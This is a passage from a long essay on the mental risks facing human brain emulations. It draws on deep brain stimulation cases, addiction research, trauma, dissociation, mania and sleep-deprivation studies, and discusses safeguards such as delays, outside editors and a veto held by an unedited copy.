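A Dutch case is harder to classify, because the man chose the altered state before he was in it. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease whose stimulator let him move but also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts. Reducing the stimulation restored his insight but left him bedridden, and no setting in between was good enough. Leentjens (2017) recalls that the gap between too little stimulation and too much had narrowed as the disease progressed.

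The doctors turned the stimulation down and asked him to choose. They judged him competent in that state, and he chose to be mobile and manic. He therefore went to live in a psychiatric hospital, under a legal order he had agreed to in advance.

He had lived with the stimulator for three years, so he knew a good deal about both lives, as Mill's test requires. Nothing suggests that he wanted mania for its own sake, and the alternative, being unable to get out of bed, was terrible. His decision shows that an unaltered mind can reasonably choose a state in which its later judgement will be poor. A rule against all edits that impair judgement would have prevented that choice. But once he was manic, nobody could have relied on him to say whether the arrangement should continue. The doctors could turn the current down until he was competent and ask him again, which is roughly like restarting an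 upload from a checkpoint.

### Wanting more without enjoying it more

The usual treatment for Parkinson's disease is L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. A small minority of patients take far more than their doctors prescribe, a condition called dopamine dysregulation syndrome. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that some of them visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. More recent research suggests that their craving can be strongest just after a dose, although early reports assumed that it came only as the drug wore off. These patients want the drug more than others do, but they don't necessarily like it more.

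Robinson and Berridge have argued since 1993 that dopamine drives wanting rather than pleasure. In one experiment behind this idea, rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in key areas never sought out food or any other reward, but they still licked their lips like normal rats when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. L-dopa raises dopamine in healthy people without making them report more pleasure, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*.

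In their theory of addiction, repeated doses of a drug, with gaps in between, make a vulnerable person's dopamine system react more strongly. This heightened reaction can last for years after the person stops taking the drug. Reminders of the drug then set off a stronger urge to take it, even if it has become no more enjoyable, and taking it can strengthen the reaction further.

If they are right, the proofreader may misunderstand his own edit. He wants to enjoy his work, but strengthening his response to dopamine may only make him feel driven to do it. Robinson and Berridge describe rats in which researchers stimulated part of the amygdala whenever the animals encountered a rod that gave painful electric shocks. The rats kept returning to touch the rod, and even climbed over a barrier to reach it. An emulation could likewise keep making an edit to its own settings that it didn't enjoy.

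Some researchers argue that addiction is never compulsive, since addicts respond to incentives and often resist their urges. Robinson and Berridge reply that addicts do make choices, but that an abnormally strong urge can distort the process of choosing and carry "choice with it". Asking whether an emulation had freely approved its latest edit would therefore be a poor safeguard. The emulation might give clear reasons and be free to refuse, but still approve nearly every time.

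Most patients who take these drugs don't lose control of their behavior. F. R. Pezzella and colleagues (2005) found dopamine dysregulation in about 3% of 202 patients. Other compulsions are more common, especially with drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. Robinson and Berridge say that up to 45% of people taking those drugs can develop strong new urges, such as gambling or binge eating. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) found that 13.6% of 3,090 patients had an impulse control disorder when surveyed. Following patients for years reveals more cases than a single survey does, because some cases come and go.

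### Does brain stimulation change who someone is?

Brain stimulation would be better evidence about what edits might do to values if it often changed people's personalities. Frederic Gilbert, whose interviews with epilepsy patients were discussed earlier, doubted many ethicists' assumption that it does. For a paper published online in 2018, he, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen searched more than 1,500 articles for evidence that deep brain stimulation alters personality, identity or autonomy. They found many theoretical papers but few first-hand studies, and concluded that the debate rested largely on speculation and single cases.

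Gilbert argues that nobody has measured these changes well enough to say how common they are or what causes them. Parkinson's disease itself changes people, and so does reducing their drugs after the operation. He doesn't claim that the changes never happen. He and other colleagues interviewed Parkinson's patients in 2017, and some of them felt estranged from themselves after surgery.

Better studies have mixed results. Catharine Lewis and colleagues (2015) asked Parkinson's patients and their carers about changes in the year after surgery to implant a brain stimulator. Six of 27 patients thought their own personality had changed, while 10 of 23 carers thought the patient's had. The carers might have blamed the stimulator for changes caused by the illness. But if they were right, several patients had changed without noticing, and an edited mind with the same problem would be a poor judge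 of its own edits.

In a randomised trial with 251 patients, Eugénie Lhommée and colleagues (2018) found that compulsive and overexcited behaviour decreased in patients who received stimulation through an electrode in the brain and increased in those who had only drugs. The likely reason is that the stimulated patients could take much less medication. On average, then, stimulation helped these patients break a self-reinforcing habit.

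### How much the cases prove

Andres Lozano and colleagues estimated in 2019 that more than 160,000 people had received deep brain stimulation. The few who couldn't stop adjusting their stimulators are rare exceptions. However, doctors don't publish every case, and most patients can change the settings only within limits that a clinic sets. Addiction isn't inevitable with drugs either. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted and fewer than 4% of those who receive opioids for pain develop a problem.

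The patients were also ill, and often desperate. An electrode affects every cell near its tip, so its pleasant effects are hard to separate from its side effects. An emulation could change one type of receptor in one circuit, which might avoid the anxiety that Synofzik's patient felt at five volts. But that anxiety was what made him want to stop, so more precise edits could be safer in other ways but more likely to escalate.

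Most people don't escalate, but that is less reassuring for a mind that makes many different kinds of edit. Suppose an emulation tries 100 kinds of edit once each. For 99 of them, each edit leads to an average of half an edit more of the same kind, so each kind produces about two edits in total, and together they produce about 198. For the hundredth kind, each edit leads to an average of 1.2 more. After 20 rounds, that kind has produced about 225 edits, more than all the others combined. The figures are invented, but they show how a rare kind of edit could come to dominate because the emulation keeps repeating it.

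### Parfit's young Russian

Philosophers have long asked whether an earlier self should be able to overrule a later one. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

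In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the man now asking can't release her from it. But the older man may have learned something, for example that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year. His wife would then have to decide whether he had changed his mind for that reason or because he had come to like being rich.

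If he were an emulation, she could restart a saved copy of him as a young man and tell him about the moneylenders. If the young man agreed that the plan was bad, she could revoke the document without betraying him. This test separates changes of mind caused by new facts from those caused by altered wants, though it would work less well for anything a person can learn only by living through it.

### Limits that someone else enforces

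An emulation could install a program that blocks further edits after a certain point. But if it later wanted to get around the program, it might find a way, as Portenoy's patient did when she tampered with her stimulator. It is safer to give control of further edits to someone whose wishes the earlier ones haven't altered. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed 565 people with bipolar disorder in Britain about a similar arrangement, and 82% supported directives that let doctors treat them later against the wishes they express while ill.

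A stricter rule would let an emulation propose edits but never make them. Other people, perhaps including older versions of itself, would carry them out and watch the results. An emulation that wanted more edits could still keep asking until it found a willing editor, like the patients who collected prescriptions from several neurologists, so all the editors would need to share their records. The editors would also gain great power over the emulation. An employer who controlled the edits could make a worker love the job, and the worker would then sincerely approve of what the employer had done.

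Compulsory delays would help with passing urges. Alexander describes playing a computer game at midnight when he has work the next day. Ten more minutes always seems harmless, so he can go on until sunrise. If he decides early in the evening to stop at midnight, then at midnight he can see his choice as stopping or playing all night. A cooling-off period would work in much the same way for an emulation that had just enjoyed an edit.

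But a delay doesn't help if the edit that distorts the emulation's judgement stays in place during it. Robinson and Berridge say that craving for a drug can be stronger after a month without it than in the first few days, so a month's delay might end when the craving is stronger than when it began. And at a speed factor of 1,000, a subjective month takes only 43 minutes, which is hardly enough time for anyone outside to review the case.

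### A veto for the original

An unmodified copy of the emulation could have a veto over every edit. In Gandhi's case, somebody would restart the original Gandhi after each pill and ask him whether to allow the next. He would stop after five pills. The same copy has to decide every time. If the emulation replaced the saved copy with its edited self after each round, the 95% Gandhi would decide whether to go down to 90%, and he would say yes.

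The edited mind might also be cleverer than the copy and good at persuading it. If it has a 5% chance of talking a freshly restarted copy into a bad edit, it has a 64% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, because the copy never remembers the earlier ones. So the number of appeals needs a limit, and the copy should see a record of them. The copy is also a person, and might not like spending its whole life reviewing somebody else's plans.

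The main objection to all these safeguards is that they can lock in a mistake. The original might have been a slave owner who would veto any edit that increased his sympathy for slaves, or a severely depressed person who was certain that any happier version of themselves was deluded. The earlier version isn't necessarily wiser, and an emulation that sets limits before its first edit does so when it knows least about what editing is like.

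How much this matters depends on how many of the proposed edits are good. In a hypothetical case, the edited mind would approve 95% of good edits and 80% of harmful ones, while the original would approve 60% of the good and 20% of the harmful. Assuming good and harmful edits matter equally, the original is a much better judge when the two are equally common. When good edits outnumber harmful ones by more than about 1.7 to 1, the edited mind is the better judge, because the original would block too many improvements. Harmful edits probably deserve extra weight, since a mind that no longer wants to undo one may keep it for centuries.

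The original's veto could also be limited to certain edits. It might cover edits to wants and to the wish for further edits, but not to eyesight or vocabulary. The edited mind could still change its values through experience and argument, as the nobleman did when he learned about the moneylenders. But if argument never moved the slave owner's emulation, a permanent veto on edits to wants would leave him as he was. If the veto expired after a few decades, he could then edit his wants, but so could an emulation with a craving that had waited for the veto to end.

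## What trauma and dissociation suggest

An emulation that never edited itself could still break down because of what happened to it. It might wake up and find it was a copy, or learn that its operators were about to delete it. No human has had either experience, but researchers have studied for decades how people respond to other terrible events and what makes people feel that they or the world are unreal.

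### Trauma and the forms of dissociation

Psychiatrists use "trauma" for an event rather than its effects. Roughly, it means facing or witnessing death, serious injury or sexual violence, or learning that one of these has happened to someone close to you. Someone has post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) if, for more than a month afterwards, they relive the event in memories or nightmares, avoid reminders of it, think worse of themselves or other people, and stay on guard.

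Dissociation is a disruption of the normal unity of self, memory, perception and body. *Dissociation and Brain Rhythms* (Grent-'t-Jong, Melloni and Uhlhaas, 2021) describes its main forms. In depersonalisation, people feel disconnected from themselves, often as if watching from outside. In derealisation, their surroundings seem distant or dreamlike. Some people lose their memories of a stressful period or become confused about who they are. In dissociative identity disorder, the most severe form, two or more identities seem to take turns controlling the person. *Dreams and Dissociation* (van Heugten-van der Kloet and Lynn, 2020) reports that 1–3% of the general population and 4–14% of psychiatric patients have dissociative symptoms.

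People with derealisation generally know that the world hasn't changed, which distinguishes them from people with psychosis. *Lifting the veil*, a study of their visual perception, found that they can still judge whether a particular image is real. Derealisation would be awkward to diagnose in an emulation, because an emulation in a simulated room would be correct to say that the room wasn't real. A doctor would have to ask whether the room felt less real than it had the week before.

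### How often trauma leads to disorder

Kessler, Aguilar-Gaxiola and colleagues (2017), in *Trauma and PTSD in the WHO World Mental Health Surveys*, analysed interviews with 68,894 people in 24 countries. About 70% had experienced at least one of 29 kinds of trauma. Many earlier surveys asked about PTSD only after each person's worst trauma, which overstates how often trauma leads to the disorder. These interviewers also asked about one trauma picked at random from each person's life. After weighting the answers to represent all traumas, the researchers found that only 4% had led to PTSD.

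The risk varies enormously between kinds of event.

| Event | Risk of PTSD | Average duration of symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Rape | 19.0% | 9 years |
| Kidnapping | 11.0% | 10 years |
| Unexpected death of a loved one | 5.4% | 3 years |
| Combat | 3.6% | 13 years |
| Car accident | 2.6% | 4 years |
| Natural disaster | 0.3% | 1 year |

A minority who stay ill for decades raise these averages. Among people whose PTSD came from something other than war, 25–40% lose all their symptoms within a year.

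The 4% figure is probably too low. When clinicians re-interviewed some of the participants, the survey had detected only 38% of the cases they diagnosed. A rough correction would double the estimate. But PTSD usually falls short of breakdown, because most people who have it still think coherently and know what is real.

The highest risks come from violence that one person inflicts on another, often a partner. This is a bad sign for emulations, because most of the shocks they might suffer would be deliberate acts by their operators. An emulation whose owner copied it without permission and forced it to work would be more like a kidnapping victim than a flood victim.

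### Most people cope

The psychologist George Bonanno describes four typical ways people respond to a shock. According to *Psychosocial stress from pre- to post-pandemic times*, he puts 55–65% of people in the resilient group, who stay fairly well despite some temporary distress. Another 15–25% become ill and recover, 5–30% stay ill, and up to 15% get worse later. Isaac Galatzer-Levy, Sandy Huang and Bonanno (2018) reviewed 54 studies and found that, on average, about two thirds of people were resilient.

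Estimates of resilience vary widely between studies. *Operationalising resilience in longitudinal studies* lists rates from 35% among survivors of the SARS epidemic to 77% in Galatzer-Levy's study of police officers. The SARS study used a stricter standard, requiring good physical as well as psychological functioning. Frank Infurna and Suniya Luthar (2016) reanalysed data on people who had divorced or lost a spouse or job, and found far fewer resilient people when they relaxed some common modelling assumptions. It is safer to say that most people avoid lasting illness than that most are barely affected.

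Yudkowsky warned that an edited mind might seem well for a long time and then go mad. Delayed reactions to trauma are slightly more reassuring. *An umbrella review of psychological capacity and mental health trajectories* reports that people whose PTSD developed late already had more symptoms in the first months than those who stayed well, and that few of them were symptom-free then. So someone watching an emulation after a shock would have a fair chance of seeing early signs. Such signs may not appear if an edit slowly distorts how the emulation learns.

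### One shock or many

*Prevalence and associated factors of depression and posttraumatic stress disorder* reports that many studies have found PTSD to be more common among people who have lived through more numerous or more intense traumatic events. *Gender differences in response to war-related trauma and posttraumatic stress disorder* describes an extreme case, in which 89% of the Congolese refugees interviewed in Uganda had PTSD. Many had been raped or had witnessed murder.

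Repeated trauma doesn't always make people more vulnerable, however. Kessler and colleagues found that people who had already suffered physical violence had about three times the usual odds of PTSD when it happened again. But for people who had taken part in combat or similar violence, the odds after another such experience were 70% lower. They may have learned to cope, or those who coped badly may have left the fighting.

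The difference matters greatly over a long series of shocks. Suppose the first shock carries a 4% risk of PTSD. In the table, that risk stays the same, rises by a quarter or falls by a quarter with each further shock.

| Shocks | Constant risk | Each shock sensitises | Each shock hardens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 18% | 29% | 12% |
| 10 | 34% | 77% | 14% |

The changes of a quarter are invented, but the results show why a mind's response to its first shock says little about its tenth.

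Whether someone can stop what is happening to them also matters. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to pairs of dogs. One dog in each pair could end the shocks for both by pressing a panel with its head, so the two received the same shocks but only one had control. The next day, most of the dogs that had lacked control made little attempt to escape new shocks, even though they could have jumped over a low barrier. The dogs that had been in control escaped normally. *Dissociation in Borderline Personality Disorder* describes a theory that people dissociate as a defence against threats they have little or no chance of escaping, because dissociation numbs pain and gives them some inner distance from what is happening.

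An accurate emulation of a human brain would probably survive a single shock, even one as strange as waking up inside a computer. Repeated harm that it couldn't stop would be much more dangerous. Operators could prevent the harm from accumulating by restarting the emulation from a checkpoint after each bad experience, but the emulation would also lose anything it had learned about coping.

People differ widely in how well they cope with trauma, and copying would remove most of this variety. A company that put a thousand different people through the same ordeal could expect a minority to become ill, but a thousand copies of one person might nearly all cope or nearly all become ill. Careful selection would therefore matter more when choosing one person to scan than when choosing a crew of different people.

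### Feeling unreal without a trauma

Virtual reality can cause mild dissociation in healthy people. Brown University's *VR and Reality Dissociation* describes a 2010 experiment in which Frederick Aardema and colleagues found that 30 people had more dissociative symptoms after a session in virtual reality. Carina Peckmann and colleagues later found a similar effect in a randomised trial, though the symptoms were mild and soon passed, according to PsyPost's *Virtual reality can induce mild and transient symptoms of depersonalization and derealization* (2022). The researchers caution that they tested only one game and only healthy people.

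Other experiments suggest how this might happen. In *Out-of-body experience in virtual reality induces acute dissociation* (2018), Van Heugten-van der Kloet, Cosgrave and colleagues had 25 people wear a headset that showed live video of themselves from a camera in front of them. Seeing their own bodies from outside caused some dissociation. In *Virtual reality training of lucid dreaming*, several people who were new to virtual reality felt detached for an hour or two after playing a game. The researchers suggest the novelty may have been responsible.

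An emulation would never leave virtual reality. If the feeling comes from novelty or from switching between two worlds, it should fade within days or weeks as the emulation gets used to its virtual surroundings. If it comes from flaws in what the emulation sees and feels, it could last until somebody fixed them.

Ketamine has much stronger effects. This anaesthetic blocks NMDA receptors, the type that antibodies attack in the encephalitis described earlier. At low doses it causes gaps in memory, distorted perception and out-of-body experiences, as Tian, Lewis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Characterizing brain dynamics during ketamine-induced dissociation and subsequent interactions with propofol*. These effects wear off within hours. Two to four times the dose makes people unconscious.

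Meditation shows that a change in attention can also be enough to disturb the mind. For *The varieties of contemplative experience* (2017), Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues interviewed Western Buddhists about distressing or disabling experiences connected with their practice. *Dietary changes as a risk factor and remedy for meditation-related challenges* reports that they identified 59 kinds of difficulty, including changes in perception, emotion and the sense of self. A later paper from the same project, *I was trying to save the world*, is about meditators who developed ideas resembling delusions.

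Lindahl's study of 60 meditators can't show how common such problems are, because the researchers chose people who had had them. *Unpleasant meditation-related experiences in regular meditators* cites a survey of 342 meditators in which 25% reported unwanted effects. Most were brief, and they were more likely when people meditated alone or for long sessions. In another survey, 32% of 1,120 meditators had felt fear, dread or terror during or just after meditating. Neither survey had a comparison group, and some people take up meditation because they are already anxious.

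Meditators also interpret the same experience in different ways. *Progress or Pathology?* reports that Buddhist communities often regard certain disturbing experiences as a normal part of the path. A practitioner whose sense of self fades might therefore feel either that she is making progress or that she is losing her mind. Operators could prepare a volunteer by explaining before the scan what the first days might feel like, but they would have to avoid dismissing a real fault in the emulation as normal.

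### A slow rhythm at the back of the brain

The best study of how dissociation works, *Deep posteromedial cortical rhythm in dissociation* (Vesuna, Kauvar and colleagues, 2020), began with mice. Ketamine made neurons in a deep layer of their retrosplenial cortex, near the midline at the back of the brain, fire together rhythmically, one to three times a second. Two other dissociative drugs produced the same rhythm, but a sedative, an opioid painkiller and LSD didn't.

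A mouse can't report feeling detached, so the researchers placed the mice on a hot surface. Mice normally flick their paws away and then lick them. With enough ketamine, the mice still flicked their paws but stopped licking them, as if they noticed the heat but didn't mind it. At about half that dose, the rhythm didn't appear and the mice licked their paws as usual.

The researchers then tested whether the rhythm caused the change. They altered the neurons so that light could switch them on and off, and did this twice a second without giving any drug. These mice licked their paws less than mice whose neurons didn't respond to light. The researchers also disabled the gene for HCN1, an ion channel that helps neurons fire rhythmically, only in the retrosplenial cortex. Ketamine now produced a much weaker rhythm, and the mice licked their paws again.

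They also studied a patient with epilepsy who felt dissociated just before seizures. At those moments, electrodes recorded a rhythm of about three cycles a second in the corresponding part of the patient's brain. When doctors stimulated the places where this rhythm had appeared, the patient felt dissociated in 11 of 13 attempts, compared with 1 of 105 elsewhere in the cortex. The patient compared one of these experiences to being a pilot who is forced out of his seat but can still see the instruments.

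Grent-'t-Jong and colleagues doubt that the rhythm explains dissociation in general. People usually dissociate on less than 1 milligram per kilogram, but the dose that affected the mice corresponds to 2–3 in people, so the mice may have been partly losing consciousness. The doctors also stimulated the patient 50 times a second, while the rhythm repeats three times a second. Studies of people who dissociate have linked the experience to other rhythms and to a much wider network of brain areas.

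Tian and colleagues found some support for this when they recorded brain activity in ten epilepsy patients given a low dose of ketamine. The three-cycle rhythm grew stronger in the expected area, but also in part of the frontal cortex. It grew much stronger still when seven of the patients received propofol, an anaesthetic that isn't known for causing dissociation. However, propofol made them unconscious, which may have hidden any dissociation. A review, *Shared clinical and neural features of PTSD, dissociative disorders, and limbic epilepsy*, says that the rhythm in people on ketamine correlates with what they feel. Tian's study had too few patients and too crude a questionnaire to test whether a stronger rhythm meant stronger dissociation.

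Even a partial understanding of the mechanism behind dissociation allows predictions that a correlation doesn't. Surveys show that abused people dissociate more often than others, but an engineer can't use that to predict how a badly modelled ion channel would affect an emulation. If Vesuna and colleagues are right, faults in the emulation's HCN1 channels or NMDA receptors could make it feel permanently detached even if nothing bad had ever happened to it. Correcting the fault would then help more than therapy. An emulation made of simple point neurons, which have no ion channels, might be unable to dissociate in this way, and its calm under stress would not show that the original person would have been calm.

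Knowing the mechanism would also let operators check for dissociation by looking for the rhythm in the emulation's posteromedial cortex. They would need to adjust for its speed, since at a speed factor of 1,000, three cycles per subjective second become 3,000 per outside second. Given the propofol result, finding the rhythm wouldn't prove that the emulation was dissociating, but it would be a good reason to ask whether it was.

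### Whether trauma or suggestion divides a mind

Dissociative identity disorder looks like the most relevant diagnosis for a mind that others can copy and split, but psychiatrists disagree about what causes it. *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* describes the trauma model, in which a child who suffers severe, long-lasting abuse learns to dissociate to survive, often because the abuser is someone the child depends on. In one version of the theory, the child never combines these experiences into a single self, and the experiences develop into separate identities.

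On the sociocognitive model, the disorder is a role that suggestible people learn from therapists, films or their culture. The psychologist Nicholas Spanos, whom *Fact or Factitious?* quotes, reduced the role to a few rules. The patient behaves as if several people live in one body, treats the person who came to the appointment as one of them, and switches to another when the therapist signals. The other symptoms then follow without further coaching.

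Each side has some good evidence. *Dissociation, trauma, and borderline personality disorder* cites a meta-analysis that found strong links between dissociation and abuse by caregivers. *Dissociative Part-Dependent Resting-State Activity in Dissociative Identity Disorder* reports that people with the disorder aren't especially prone to fantasy, and that healthy women and actors who tried to imitate patients' identities failed to reproduce the patients' brain and body patterns. This counts against simple pretence, but a role that someone has lived for years might leave traces that an actor can't reproduce after brief practice.

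The strongest evidence that suggestion may contribute to dissociative identity disorder is historical. Doctors had reported very few cases before the 1970s, when a bestselling book and a television film about a patient called Sybil made the disorder famous. They diagnosed thousands in the following decades, though better recognition could explain part of this increase. In memory tests, Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues found that information given to one identity was often available to another that claimed not to know it, so the identities seem less separate than they feel to the patient.

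Trauma may make some people prone to dissociate, while their culture shapes the form their dissociation takes. *Dissociative Part-Dependent Resting-State Activity in Dissociative Identity Disorder* defends the trauma model but accepts that culture influences every mental disorder. If both contribute, learning that it has copies isn't enough to make a mind divide. Even patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated rarely describe themselves as two people.

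The two models imply different risks. If childhood trauma is essential, an emulation of a healthy adult has already passed the dangerous age, and knowing that it could be copied or paused should not give it multiple identities. Severe abuse could still make it dissociate in other ways. If suggestion matters more, the risk comes from how people talk to the emulation. An operator who asked it every morning which version was speaking would be giving it much the kind of cue that Spanos thought leads people to present multiple identities. The risk would be greatest for an emulation with the combined memories of two copies that had lived apart, because it would have some reason to give two answers.

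However, two copies that run separately don't have this disorder. They are two minds with two brains, like twins who share a childhood, so it isn't a sign of illness that each means somebody different by "I".

### Experiences that uploading could add

Human evidence is more helpful for some of an emulation's likely shocks than for others.

| Experience | Nearest human cases | How closely they apply |
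|---|---|---|
| Losing hours to a pause | general anaesthesia | closely |
| Losing years to a pause | long comas, long imprisonment | loosely |
| Having a changed body | virtual bodies, amputation | closely at first, loosely over years |
| Learning of its own deletion | a fatal diagnosis | loosely |
| Learning that a copy will survive it | none | not at all |
| Waking as a copy | none | not at all |

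A short pause should be the easiest to bear, since most of the millions of people who have a general anaesthetic each year aren't troubled by losing a few hours. After a pause of twenty years, an emulation might find that its parents had died and its children were older than it was. People who wake from long comas or leave prison after decades face similar losses, but unlike the emulation, they have aged, and coma patients usually have brain injuries.

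People can accept a new body quickly. *Presence Is Reality* describes an experiment in which men saw a life-size female body from a first-person perspective in virtual reality, with matching sensations of touch, and felt that it was their own. There is little evidence about longer periods in a virtual body. *Body-technology interfaces* proposes a "virtual depersonalization disorder", in which people who have spent a long time in one come to feel estranged from their physical body. The proposal rests on individual reports and isn't an established diagnosis. An emulation with no physical body to return to might avoid the problem, unless its operators kept changing its virtual body.

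Genetic testing for Huntington's disease offers some evidence about how people react to learning in advance of their own death. The disease is incurable and fatal, and the test can show decades ahead whether someone will develop it. Elisabeth Almqvist and colleagues (1999) collected reports on 4,527 people who had taken the test and found that only 44, about 1%, had afterwards killed themselves, attempted suicide or entered a psychiatric hospital. But many had received good news, and all had chosen to take the test, usually with counselling. An emulation might have no choice about being told, and might get only an hour's notice of its death.

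Waking as a copy has no real human equivalent. Adults who discover that they were adopted learn that their parents weren't who they thought, but not that somebody else lived through their childhood. Some people with brain damage or psychosis believe that a relative is a duplicate, but their distress is a poor guide to what an emulation would feel, because they are mistaken and the emulation would be right about itself.

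An emulation's reaction to being restored from a backup would probably depend on what it believed about personal identity. Suppose its operators tell it on Friday that they will delete it and restart the copy they saved on Monday. If it regards that copy as itself, it would expect to lose four days of memories, much as a patient can lose an evening to a sedative; otherwise, it would expect to die. The operators could ask the volunteer about this before the scan, but someone who found the idea easy to accept then might feel differently when facing deletion.

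## What mood disorders and psychosis suggest

Careful operators could protect an emulation from most shocks, but people also become manic, depressed or psychotic without a shock, and many later recover with the same brain. These illnesses show how a mind can fail without visible damage. Mania is a misleading guide to what speeding up a mind would do, although the two seem similar.

### Illnesses that hardly show on a scan

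People with bipolar disorder have periods of mania or its milder form, hypomania, and usually periods of depression too. Depression means weeks of low mood or lost interest, along with changes in sleep, appetite, energy or concentration. In psychosis, people hear or see things that aren't there, have delusions or think in a badly disordered way. Schizophrenia is the best-known psychotic disorder, but severe mania and severe depression can also involve psychosis.

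Doctors can't diagnose any of these from a brain scan. Theo van Erp and colleagues (2016) compared about 2,000 people with schizophrenia with about 2,500 healthy people. Of the deep brain structures they measured, the hippocampus differed most, and was on average 0.46 standard deviations smaller in the patients. Two bell curves that far apart still overlap by 82%. For depression, Lianne Schmaal and colleagues (2016) found a difference of only 0.14 standard deviations, which means an overlap of 94%.

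Microscopes show that some neurons in people with schizophrenia have fewer of the tiny spines that receive signals from other cells, and an accurate scan would copy this loss. But structure can't explain how quickly mood disorders and psychosis come and go. *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder* (Bos, Schreuder and colleagues, 2022) describes a 27-year-old woman who abruptly became manic in the eighth week of the study and depressed in the fifteenth. The layout of her brain can't have changed much in seven weeks, so the fault was probably in how her brain regulated its activity.

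### What may go wrong in psychosis

Many people with psychosis release too much dopamine in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposed in 2003 that dopamine normally marks events as important, so an excess makes trivial ones seem full of meaning. For example, a patient might feel that a stranger's cough on the bus must be a signal. On this account, a delusion is the patient's attempt to explain such feelings.

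Most antipsychotic drugs block dopamine receptors, which fits Kapur's idea, but they don't help everyone. In 2024 American regulators approved a drug for schizophrenia that acts on receptors for a different transmitter, acetylcholine. The drug may still reduce dopamine activity indirectly.

Other researchers think the brain gives too much weight to its own expectations. Albert Powers, Christoph Mathys and Philip Corlett (2017) repeatedly played people a faint tone while showing them a pattern, then sometimes showed the pattern in silence. Everyone occasionally reported hearing the tone anyway, but people who regularly heard voices reported it much more often.

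A third group of theories concerns network stability. *Dynamical system modeling in schizophrenia* reviews models of this kind, including one by Marco Loh, Edmund Rolls and Gustavo Deco (2007). When they weakened both the NMDA receptors and the inhibition in a simulated network, it began to jump between patterns of activity without any input. They suggested that hallucinations and delusions might arise in a similar way.

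These accounts are compatible, since weak NMDA signalling can both destabilise a network and disturb dopamine release. Fixing a psychotic emulation's dopamine settings might therefore not cure it.

### Racing thoughts

Manic people talk fast, jump from one idea to the next and feel their thoughts racing. If a modest speedup can put someone in hospital, running a mind a thousand times faster sounds disastrous.

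Mania speeds up only part of the mind, whereas running an emulation faster would speed up all of it. Imagine a woman who normally has ten ideas an hour and can properly consider twelve. When she is manic she has thirty but can still consider only twelve, so she may act on some of the other eighteen without thinking. An emulation of her normal mind running 1,000 times faster would have 10,000 ideas per hour of outside time and could consider 12,000, so its judgement would keep up as well as hers normally does.

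By the scaling argument, a uniform speed-up changes no ratio inside the mind, including the ratio of waking to sleep. A healthy person might be awake for 16 hours and asleep for 8, a ratio of two to one. Someone who is manic might sleep for only three hours and still feel rested, which makes the ratio seven to one. At a speed factor of 1,000, the healthy person would be awake for about 58 seconds and asleep for about 29, which is still two to one.

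Thoughts also feel fast only compared with a person's usual pace. Emily Pronin and Daniel Wegner (2006) had students read statements unusually quickly or slowly. The fast readers felt happier, more energetic and more powerful, even when the statements were gloomy. A uniformly accelerated emulation would read at its normal subjective pace, so it shouldn't feel these effects. By most measures, manic patients don't think faster than healthy people, and they often do worse on timed tests of attention.

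Uneven changes to an emulation could resemble mania much more closely.

| Change to the emulation | What gets out of step | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything runs 1,000 times faster | nothing inside the mind | ordinary thought |
| Ideas come faster but judgement doesn't | ideas and the time to weigh them | racing thoughts, rash decisions |
| Neurons speed up but sleepiness keeps its old pace | time awake and tiredness | days without sleep |
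| Rewards have a stronger effect | wanting and caution | overspending, grand plans |

What the third row describes could happen by accident. If engineers ran an emulation at a speed factor of 5 but left its sleepiness tied to the outside clock, it would need 80 subjective hours to become as tired as a person is after 16. What the fourth row describes could result from the proofreader's edit to his dopamine response. Changing a small part of the brain can be enough to cause mania, as it was for the Parkinson's patient with the brain stimulator.

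### Days without sleep

Few modern experiments keep people awake for 80 hours, because researchers now consider it unethical to go much beyond 48. Waters, Chiu and colleagues (2018) therefore turned to older studies for *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis*. They found 21, lasting one to eleven nights, with 760 healthy participants in total. The symptoms appeared in much the same order each time.

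| Subjective time awake | Typical new symptoms | Outside time at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 24–48 hours | distorted vision, anxiety, feeling unreal | 1.4–2.9 minutes |
| 48–90 hours | complex hallucinations, jumbled thoughts | 2.9–5.4 minutes |
| After 72 hours | delusions | 4.3 minutes |
| About 5 days | a state resembling acute psychosis | 7.2 minutes |

One man came to feel responsible for the conflict between Egypt and Israel, and thought a female secret agent in Florida was trying to get him back to the Suez Canal. Another was sure his fellow participants were going to stab him with a penknife. In one experiment, all 12 participants accepted an imaginary hat as real. A team of sleep-deprived emulations might likewise confirm one another's mistakes.

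The share of people who had such experiences varied greatly between studies. In the largest, which kept 350 soldiers awake for 112 hours, only 11% reported hallucinations or other distortions of perception. In several smaller studies every participant did, perhaps because the researchers watched them more closely. Stress may also have contributed, since staff had to keep exhausted people walking. Most participants recovered after sleeping for about half as long as they had been awake. A few remained confused, manic or deluded for days or weeks, and two of these turned out to have a history of mental illness.

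Sleep loss also affects mood, but its effect depends on the state someone is already in. Katie Lewis and colleagues (2017) surveyed more than 3,000 people with bipolar disorder, and a fifth said lost sleep had triggered periods of high mood. Since mania reduces sleep, the two can reinforce each other. Yet a night without sleep relieves depression in about half of patients, most of whom relapse after they next sleep.

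All this makes it risky to edit an emulation so that it never needs sleep. Engineers could easily remove the feeling of tiredness, but the emulation would then stay awake without noticing that anything was wrong. They would also have to replace whatever sleep does for the brain, and scientists disagree about what that is. Part of it may be maintenance that a computer model doesn't need, such as clearing away waste.

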